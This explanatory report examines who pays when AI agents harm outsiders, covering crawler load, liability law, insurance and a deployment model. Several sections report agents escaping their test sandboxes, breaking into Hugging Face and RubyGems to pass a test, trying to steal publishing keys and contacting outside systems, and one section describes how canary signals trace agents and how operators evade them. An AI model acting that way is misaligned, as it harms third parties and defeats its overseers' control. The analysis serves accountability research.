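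This works only if the site can tell which company sent each request. If one company can pose as two, it gets 20 free requests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator may see that a price-monitoring agent is overwhelming its interface without knowing whose agent it is.

When requests are anonymous, other anonymous visitors tend to suffer. GitHub said in its report for December 2025 that a traffic spike, mainly on its search pages, did not affect logged-in users. After an incident in June, GitHub said it was considering new routing for the parts of its site that signed-out visitors share with automated workflows.

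The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) says that better-identified bots get higher limits, which gives bot owners a reason to identify themselves. It also says that the foundation blocks or slows about a quarter of automated requests. Some crawler operators get around such limits by buying access to people's home internet connections. Their bots are then hard to distinguish from readers, who increasingly have to prove to websites that they are human.

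Heavy users can also pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, which IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* describes as designed for large companies. But a company that takes the free pages without being caught pays nothing. Some of the most sought-after material also wasn't available in bulk in 2025. HaeB, a contributor to Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, pointed out that Wikimedia's image collection had not had a public bulk download for over a decade. Mueller agreed that offering one could help researchers, but replied that bots also scraped material that was already available in bulk.

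A website can block a visitor without losing much only if it doesn't need that visitor. Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). But Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, and its search engine supplies roughly 88% of the visits that *terms.txt* counts as referrals. A site that blocked Google's crawler to save capacity could lose most of those visits.

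## Who pays when an agent breaks into or damages other people's systems?

The victim pays first. When an AI lab's test agents break into another company's systems, the hacked company pays for the cleanup, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). In the break-ins of 2026, the developers later bore some of the harm too, mostly as lost training time and attention from governments. How much they bore depended heavily on whether anyone found out whose agents were responsible.

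### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining "limited private data". Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

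The agents took little, but Hugging Face had to work out what they had done. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, presumably using software for much of the work. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that outside forensic specialists helped. The break-in also revealed flaws that Hugging Face could then fix, but a security tester working with its permission could have found them without using stolen credentials.

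Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on July 20, after one of its own security alerts, and came forward the next day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

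The Cyprus Mail reports that Delangue has no plans to sue, although he fears attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. His decision is understandable, since a lawsuit can take years and the damage seems to have been limited. But it means that even a well-known victim that knows who harmed it may not make the responsible company pay.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download packages of Ruby code. On May 11 and 12, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. The registry closed new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team wrote at the time that they had "been on this for hours".

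Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known whose agents had attacked RubyGems until September, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced the packages to the company in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents' methods matched those of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own after they took over a little-used German wiki. The RubyGems agents had been collecting British local council documents that were publicly available online.

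OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). That statement leaves out the more serious finding that the agents also tried to steal keys that would have let them publish packages under other people's names. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the registry's team found no evidence that the attempt succeeded, but Kitts and colleagues can't rule out that it did.

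As far as the researchers could learn from people around RubyGems, OpenAI had never told the registry about the attack. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) suggests that OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own records or knew about it and kept quiet. Either way, the returned share for this harm was close to zero for four months.

The silence may also have harmed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A complaint from RubyGems in May might have been another warning, but RubyGems didn't know whom to complain to. In June, agents uploaded 83 more packages.

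### The record so far

Other developers have had similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations since April during misconfigured security tests, and it reported a fourth case in September. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to a lawsuit California filed in November (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

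| Victim | Loss or cleanup work | When the victim learned who was responsible | Compensation or claim | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials; five customer datasets accessed; about 17,600 actions to reconstruct | About 10 days after the break-in began | No plans to sue; a nonprofit and California have sued | OpenAI investigated, quarantined a model, delayed training and faces two lawsuits |
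| RubyGems | More than 2,000 packages to deal with; sign-ups closed for four days | About four months later, through outside researchers | None known from RubyGems; California cites the incident | None apparent until September |
| Australian government websites | Non-public data accessed, according to California | By October OpenAI said it had notified affected organizations | California cites the incident | Part of the same lawsuit |
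| Three organizations that Claude models broke into | Unauthorized access to their systems | Unclear; Anthropic's public disclosure came up to four months later | None known | Anthropic halted some tests and paused some training |

No developer seems to have announced a payment to any of these victims. Developers may have settled privately, but that would do little to warn other companies.

### Pauses in training and testing

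The developers may have lost the most from their own decisions to stop work. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. On August 18 it announced that it had paused this training for two weeks for models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

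No court ordered any of this. Neither company appears to have published a figure for its losses, but a delay could easily cost a frontier lab $20 million when it is competing to release its next model. If OpenAI lost that much and Hugging Face spent $2 million on cleanup, OpenAI lost far more than its victim did, and that would seem to create enough pressure for the selection argument to hold.

However, the harm to outsiders does not account for all of the burden on OpenAI. The same agents had caused an outage in OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one of its computing clusters, so it would have had reason to stop them even if they had never touched Hugging Face. OpenAI also says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

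The pauses did not match the harm either. The break-in at RubyGems closed a public service to new users for four days and led to no reported pause. On September 20 an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, which probably did the chatbot's owner little damage. OpenAI responded by pausing most other work with its most capable models. A developer that pauses is reacting more to what its agents might do next and what the public now knows than to what the last victim lost. Such pauses can prevent a great deal of harm, but they give the developer little reason to worry about incidents that are small, old or unknown.

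### Claims from people the agents didn't hack

Both lawsuits over Hugging Face came from someone other than the victim. In September a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

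Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI needs staff and lawyers to respond, whether or not it did anything illegal.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety. In a separate statement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

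Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the court might count violations differently, and Bonta's other demands could cost much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

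Such claims can make a developer pay even when the victim prefers not to sue. But someone still has to notice the harm, and a state is more likely to notice 700 agents attacking a famous company than one agent crashing a dentist's booking system.

### When an ordinary customer is the principal

In most of these cases the developer was both the provider and the principal, because it was training or testing its own agents. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about a company that rents an agent to do its bookkeeping or research.

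Such a company's agent should be less likely to break into anything. OpenAI ran its tests with reduced safeguards, and the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The task, which nobody would give a bookkeeping agent, also made a break-in more likely. It asked agents to exploit software, and its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

But the company might have less reason to object if a break-in did happen. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. The agents spent days hacking to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain, so their scores did not improve. Even successful cheating would have been bad for OpenAI, which runs the tests to learn what its models can do.

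A customer usually wants the result for its own sake. Suppose a property developer asks an agent for every planning document from a London council, and the agent gets them by misusing a software registry. The developer receives the documents but doesn't see that the registry closed sign-ups or that its security team lost hours of work. Under the selection argument, the developer would conclude that the agent is good at finding documents.

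An ordinary customer is also less likely to discover the problem. OpenAI had a security team, could search its agents' recorded reasoning, and could hire the security firm CrowdStrike to check its conclusions. A ten-person company probably has none of these resources, and it is unlikely to hear from fifteen attorneys general, as OpenAI did.

It can also be unclear who is responsible when two organizations run an agent together. Meta blamed its incident on Irregular, a firm that tests its models' hacking abilities. Meta said Irregular had accidentally given one of the models internet access. OpenAI has mentioned separate incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When an outside tester runs a developer's model, each may assume the other has secured it, and a victim may not know which one to approach.

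### Incidents that stay out of sight

Every case in the table became public because a developer disclosed it or somebody investigated. Kitts and colleagues were lucky that the agents had put an abbreviation of their maker's name on hundreds of packages. Security companies had studied the same packages in May and were puzzled by their purpose. If the agents had chosen random names, Kitts and colleagues would have had much less evidence.

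California's complaint gives some idea of how many incidents may be missing from public reports. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told state investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and many may have harmed nobody outside the company.

Suppose, though, that the unreported incidents harmed outsiders as much on average as the reported ones. If OpenAI bore the full cost of every reported incident and none of the others, its overall returned share would be 27 divided by 80, or about a third. The unreported incidents were probably milder, which would make the true share higher. But OpenAI can't have told investigators about incidents it hadn't discovered.

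People who count only the known cases will tend to overestimate how much of the harm falls on the agents' principals, because principals usually suffer harm when someone discovers the incident. Counting only known cases also distorts comparisons between developers. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, and customers who punish the first company will teach the second not to search.

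### Damage that spreads through shared software

Most programs contain packages that other people wrote. A programmer who needs a calendar on a website downloads one from a registry, and thousands of companies may run that same calendar without knowing who maintains it. If an agent adds harmful code to the package, the code can reach all of these companies, including hospitals or banks that have never heard of the agent's principal.

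Suppose an agent tampers with such a package during an errand worth $50 to its principal. Five thousand companies each spend two hours checking whether they installed the bad version. At $60 an hour, that costs them $600,000 in total, even if none of them installed it. Each has lost only $120, so none will sue, and they can't take their business elsewhere because they don't buy anything from the principal. Any companies that did install the bad version could lose far more, but they first have to discover that the calendar was the cause.

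The stolen keys would have mattered because the agents could have used them to publish new versions of packages that people already trusted. One of Anthropic's incidents did spread in a similar way, on a small scale. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, and it ran on 15 systems.

Shared computing services create similar chains. On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, because it was running a related test. They later used the application as a base for attacks. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised. A victim that traces such an attack back one step finds another victim and could easily blame the wrong company.

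The registry can often best limit the damage, since it can stop a bad package before thousands of people download it. But it doesn't collect the $50 from the errand, and if it closes for four days, honest programmers also have to wait.

### Why a firm that ignores outsiders' losses deploys too much

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that gives AI wide access to its systems and may suffer a breach as a result. The firm chooses how widely to deploy the AI, *a*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. With Choi's illustrative numbers for financial services, its profit is:

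profit = 4*a* − *a*²/2 − 2.5*a* × *a*/(*a* + *d*) − *d*

The AI's work is worth 4*a*. Reorganizing the firm around it costs *a*²/2, which rises faster as deployment widens. A breach does 2.5*a* of damage to the firm, which grows with *a* because a breach can spread further when the AI has access to more. The probability of a breach is *a*/(*a* + *d*), which falls as the firm spends more on security.

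If breaches did no damage, the firm would choose a deployment of 4. Its own expected losses from breaches reduce that to 1.84. In Choi's example, those losses would even lead the firm to reject a much more capable system, because the extra losses would outweigh the extra output. Choi adds that competition might push the firm to upgrade anyway.

Suppose each breach costs customers and other outsiders as much as it costs the firm. If the firm bears none of their loss, it still chooses 1.84. The table shows how its choice changes with the share of their loss returned to it, assuming the firm compensates the outsiders directly.

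| Returned share | Deployment | Security spending per unit of deployment | Firm's profit | Outsiders' uncompensated loss | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 0.58 | +1.69 | −2.91 | −1.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.24 | +0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |

A firm that ignores outsiders earns 1.69 while they lose 2.91, so everyone together would be better off if it used no AI. If the firm bears 60% of outsiders' losses, the total gains and losses cancel out. If it instead bears the whole loss, it deploys less than a third as much AI as when it ignores outsiders and spends more than twice as much on security per unit deployed.

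A regulator could limit deployment instead. But if the firm still chose its own security spending, it would spend too little, and the best limit would be stricter, at 0.26. Choi therefore treats such limits as a second-best policy, behind measures that improve security.

These figures illustrate the model and do not describe any real bank. Choi scales the firm's losses using industry data on the cost of breaches, but assumes the size of the outsiders' loss. The breaches in the model are also attacks on the firm's own AI systems, so the firm has a stake in preventing them. If a firm's agent breaks into someone else's system without harming the firm's own, the firm may not have even the incentive that reduced deployment from 4 to 1.84 in the model.

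## How much of the cost does the law return to the principal?

For most external harm, the law probably makes the principal bear only a small part of the cost. The principal usually pays only if an outsider notices the harm, traces it to the principal, has a claim that the law recognizes, pursues that claim and collects the money. Reasonable odds at each step therefore multiply to poor odds overall.

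### The odds at each step

The odds in this table are invented, but none of them seems especially harsh.

| Step | Chance of success, given success so far | Share of harm still in play |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the harm | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Somebody traces it to the principal | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The law allows recovery | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The victim pursues the claim | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| The principal can pay | 0.9 | 0.054 |

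The law then contributes 0.054 to the returned share, λ, so a principal whose agent is about to do $10,000 of harm can expect to pay $540. A $1,000 safeguard that prevented the harm would leave everyone together $9,000 better off but the principal $460 worse off, so a principal that cares only about its own money won't buy it.

Courts could in theory correct for this by awarding extra damages to the few victims who win. The total would have to be about 18.5 times the harm (1 ÷ 0.054), or $185,000 in this case. Tripling damages, as American antitrust law does, would raise λ only to 0.16. Punitive damages can go higher, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Compensation plus nine times that amount in punitive damages would total ten times the harm, which would return only 54% of it on average.

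Some reforms would raise λ much more than others. It would rise from 0.054 to only 0.06 if every principal could pay in full, but to 0.108 if tracing were perfect. If everyone with a good claim pursued it, λ would reach 0.18, which is still less than a fifth of the harm.

These figures are too pessimistic for some cases, for two reasons. λ counts everything the principal loses, including the $20,000 a company might spend on lawyers to defeat a claim. Large harms are also more likely to get through several of the steps, because people notice them and can afford to sue. A single loss of $5 million will probably end up in court, unlike five million losses of a dollar each.

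### Tracing an agent to its owner

A company identifies itself in a sales email because it wants a reply, and a customer who bought software after a false claim knows who sold it. Tracing the principal is much harder when an agent scrapes a website or breaks into a server. RubyGems took four months to learn whose agents had attacked it.

Chocron and colleagues explain that no single party holds all the evidence. The victim can see what the agent did but not which customer of which AI company was running it. The company that hosts the model has logs linking each request to an account, but it can't tell which of its many simultaneous sessions the victim is complaining about.

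The proposed solution is to plant a signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. Suppose an agent is overwhelming a supplier's website with price checks. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, adds a made-up product code to a page and records when the agent reads it. It then asks AI providers to search their logs for that code within a few moments of that time. The provider whose model processed the page finds the code in one customer's session. It can warn or suspend the customer, or identify them to the authorities through the proper legal process. The provider does not disclose other customers' sessions.

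In tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide, the search found every reference code that Chocron and colleagues had put into a conversation. Some agents summarize a web page before passing it to the model, which can remove the code, but the best-placed codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything before the model sees it, so Chocron and colleagues use signals that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many innocent sessions share any one of these signals, so the search looks for a combination. With five signals per conversation, it found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. With 10,000 other conversations going on at the time, that would be 150 false matches. A stricter search with nine signals cut the false matches to 0.2%, or 20 conversations, but found only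 79% of the marked ones. A list of 20 suspects would help an investigator get started, but being on it isn't enough evidence to punish anyone.

Operators who knew what kinds of signal to expect escaped detection more often, though this tended to make their agents perform worse. The tests used synthetic conversations, saved web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises rather than a provider's live traffic.

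Even if the method works as well in practice, it can't trace a model that runs on the operator's own computer. It is also hard to use on an agent that has already finished its work, because somebody has to know what the agent read and when. The account may belong to a software company that runs agents for thousands of customers, and the company would then have to search its own records. Providers may not be eager to help, since identifying a customer could lead the victim to sue the provider too.

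### Blaming the software

Once a victim has found the principal, the principal can't escape liability just by blaming the AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's review of American law, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Nearly every state has also adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract without human review, so a principal whose shopping agent orders 400 chairs has probably bought them.

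In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts that the chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal instead treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

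California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

These rules leave victims worse off in one respect than if a person had done the same thing. When an employee harms someone in the course of their job, the employer generally has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The victim can also sue the employee, but can't sue an AI agent. Treating the agent as a tool may also make it harder to hold the company liable as an employer would be, because a tool can't be negligent. The victim may instead have to show that the company was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

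### Proving carelessness

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) applies the Learned Hand test, which American courts sometimes use to judge carelessness, to AI. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $500,000 of damage to outsiders, for an expected loss of $5,000, and having a person approve its riskier actions would prevent this damage. A company that skips approval is negligent if approval would have cost $2,000 a year, but owes nothing if it would have cost $8,000.

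It would be wasteful to spend $8,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss, so the test gives the right answer about the precaution. But the company still imposes a $5,000 risk with every agent it runs, and pays for none of it. It may therefore run agents that earn it only $1,000 a year. *Strict liability*, a rule that would make the company pay for all the damage however careful it had been, would discourage this.

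It is also unclear how much supervision a court should expect. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much too quickly for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If so, a company may not be negligent for failing to watch every action, but it may still be negligent for giving the agent all of its passwords.

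The victim also has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose an agent cancels a supplier's orders by mistake, which costs the supplier $50,000, and proper supervision would have caught the mistake 40% of the time. Under the usual standard of proof, the supplier gets nothing, because proper supervision probably would not have prevented the loss. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule that some courts use when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The supplier would then get 40% of its loss, or $20,000. The European Union considered a rule more generous to victims, which would have presumed causation once the victim had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt it.

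### Losses that are only financial

American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, mainly because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from a huge number of people. A careless driver who hits your shop has to pay for the damage, but usually owes you nothing for blocking the road and keeping your customers away. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims for the same reason from businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes.

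Most of the harm that agents do to strangers is purely financial, and negligence law generally doesn't compensate for that kind of loss. For example, if companies spend time checking for a tampered software package and find that it damaged nothing of theirs, a negligence claim would probably fail, even if they sued together and could prove everything that happened. The rule matters less to people who dealt with the agent, since they may be able to sue over a broken contract or a lie.

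### Who accesses a website when an agent visits it?

Victims of a break-in can also sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the Act allows a civil claim for intentional access without authorization if the victim lost at least $5,000. But intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity had a dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. It also objected that Perplexity didn't label the assistant's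 visits. Labels would have allowed Amazon to block them.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. It found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act because the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but in September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

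The ruling moves responsibility under this law from the provider toward the principal, but Amazon has little reason to sue thousands of its own customers for shopping with an assistant. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* also notes the court's concern that Amazon's reading of the law could expose individual users to criminal charges. If the provider isn't responsible and nobody wants to pursue the users, the law returns almost none of the cost to principals, and the selection argument needs them to bear it.

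The court limited its decision to the facts before it and didn't rule on whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence and trespass. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) adds that retailers can still enforce their terms of service. The result might also differ for an agent that contacts a website from the provider's own servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users, which he warns could lead to inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

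A provider may also be liable as its customers' agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be liable for discrimination. The court did not decide whether the claim was right. If the theory succeeds, an applicant rejected by the same software at a hundred companies could sue the provider instead of a hundred employers.

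### Small claims and principals that can't pay

Moffatt could afford to pursue C$650 because British Columbia has an online tribunal for small disputes, where people usually represent themselves. In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers even if it wins. A lawsuit that costs $15,000 to bring and has an even chance of success isn't worth bringing for less than $30,000. The shop that lost $35 a case on drinks falsely described as sugar-free would have to buy more than 850 cases before it was worth suing.

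Victims can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, but companies often write contracts that require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. People who never dealt with the principal haven't agreed to such terms, but they may have trouble finding one another. State attorneys general can also sue, but they have time for only a few cases.

Even a victim who wins in court may not get paid. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a company has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets, because it can't lose more than it owns.

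Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to outsiders, for an expected loss of $20,000. A safer agent costs $5,000 more and removes the risk. A company with plenty of money would choose the safer agent if it expected to pay for all the damage. A company with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year and it would choose the dangerous agent.

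AI agents may make this problem more common. A business that contacted thousands of people a day used to need staff, and usually an office and some savings. One person can now do it with a laptop and a newly registered company. There is also no employee who could be sued personally if the agent goes too far, though executives might be, at least at the largest AI companies. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to Dickinson Wright.

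One remedy is to make the provider pay what its customer can't. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied this idea for products in general in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). They found that holding customers liable is enough when customers can pay for the harm they do, because they will then pay extra for safer products. When customers are all alike and can't pay in full, the best rule makes the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

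In the example, the provider of the dangerous agent would face a 2% chance each year of paying $900,000, an average of $18,000 a year, and would have to add that to its price. The small company would then pay $18,000 more for the dangerous agent and still risk $2,000 of its own money. The safer agent, at $5,000 extra, would clearly be cheaper.

The rule works less well when some customers are more likely to cause harm than others. If a provider charges everyone the same price, safer customers help pay for riskier ones, and some of the safer customers may stop buying. Hay and Spier found that it can then be better to hold only the customers liable. AI providers might have less trouble with this than most manufacturers, because they can see how customers use their models and could charge risky users more.

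But this remedy can't help much if few victims win a judgment. With the odds in the first table, only 6% of the harm leads to one. The expected liability for the dangerous agent then falls from $20,000 a year to $1,200, and even a customer who could pay any judgment would save money by choosing it.

### What provider contracts and insurance do

Providers' contracts put most of the risk on the businesses that use their AI. Meta's terms for business users, introduced on October 30, 2026, make those users "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* gives the example of a company whose AI agent on WhatsApp misstates its refund policy. The company might have to compensate the customer and also pay Meta's legal costs if the customer sued Meta.

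Other providers have similar terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for how it uses the model's output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' claims only if they concern intellectual property, such as copyright. British contracts for agents also usually leave the customer responsible for what the agent produces, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*.

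Consumers face a similar arrangement. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's September 2026 update makes users liable for transactions their autonomous agents carry out. Loyal Agents, a research project that compares these terms, points out that a business that builds agents on someone else's model can offer its customers more protection than the model's provider does.

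Outsiders can still sue the provider because they never signed these contracts. The contracts decide whether the provider can recover what it pays them from its customer, and how much the customer can recover from the provider. Anthropic limits most claims by a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $2,000 a month and owes an outsider $500,000 because of something its agent did could recover at most $24,000 from Anthropic. It might recover less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses.

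So any cost the law does return tends to fall on the customer, who chooses the agent, as the selection argument requires. But customers can respond only if they can tell which agents are likely to get them sued, and National Law Review notes that they have the least insight into how the model behaves. The provider knows much more and could often reduce the risk by changing the model, but its contracts protect it from most of the cost.

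Insurance could make legal risk easier for principals to see, because they would pay a regular premium instead of the cost of a rare lawsuit. If insurers charged less for restrained agents, principals would have a reason to choose such agents. But if an insurer charged everyone the same, its customers would have less reason to care how their agents behaved than if they were uninsured.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Meanwhile, specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have started selling insurance for AI failures, and AIUC has agents audited before insuring them. An exclusion leaves the principal with the whole legal risk, which may make the principal more careful. But if the principal is a small company, its victims may have nobody who can pay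 them.

Premiums can't fix the other weaknesses, because insurers base them on what their customers have to pay, not on what outsiders lose. If an agent does $20,000 of harm a year on average and the law returns 5.4% of it to the principal, the insurer expects to pay about $1,080.

### Which victims have the best chance

The law helps people most when they catch the other side in a lie and least when an agent wastes their time or computer capacity.

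| Harm | Main legal routes in the US | Where claims tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a counterparty or refusing what it is owed | Misrepresentation, contract and consumer-protection law | The victim never finds out, or loses too little to sue |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Antitrust law, with triple damages | Nobody can prove an agreement |
| Breaking into or damaging systems | Computer-access laws; negligence | Tracing the agent and proving intent; many losses are purely financial |
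| Using up shared capacity | Terms of service; trespass to computers | The traffic is anonymous, and each agent does little damage |
| Unwanted messages and junk submissions | Anti-spam law, mostly enforced by regulators | Most recipients can't sue and wouldn't find it worthwhile |

A claim over a lie told during a deal can get through all five steps. The victim knows who was on the other side, may have the lie in writing, and doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a computer to do anything. Moffatt won such a case without alleging a deliberate lie. The main obstacle is noticing the lie, especially when it is an invented rival offer.

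Price-fixing is harder to prove. If two agents exchange emails about a minimum price, they leave evidence of an agreement, and their principals may be liable. If each agent has simply learned not to undercut the other, customers lose just as much but may have no claim, because American law generally prohibits agreements to keep prices high, not high prices themselves.

Computer-crime law is clearly meant to prevent break-ins, and a large company that suffers one can afford to investigate and sue. But the victim first has to find the principal and then prove that the principal is legally responsible for a break-in it never ordered.

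The law gives website owners some protection from overuse, but usually only if the traffic damages or slows their computers. When a hundred agents each send a few too many requests, the owner may be unable to show that any one of them caused the problem. Other visitors are in an even weaker position because they each lose only a fraction of a cent and don't own the server.

American federal law permits companies to send unsolicited advertising by email if they identify themselves honestly and let people opt out. Ordinary recipients can't sue under this law when a sender breaks the rules. Regulators can seek more than $50,000 for each illegal email, which is hundreds of thousands of times the eight cents that the email costs its reader. That could deter a company that expects to be caught, but regulators can investigate only a tiny share of senders.

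Other legal theories don't help recipients much either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed the company's computers. The court didn't count the time employees spent reading the emails. Someone who wastes a software project's time with a worthless bug report may not have broken any law.

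### Does the law need to change?

Herbosch thinks that existing law, with some adjustments, can handle today's agents. Legal systems have adapted to many new technologies without being rebuilt, and an AI agent resembles an ordinary product more than people assume. The developer should usually be responsible because it is best placed to make the product safer and can spread the cost through its prices. Users should be responsible when they understand a risk and take it anyway, as when a doctor relies on a tool despite knowing how often it is wrong.

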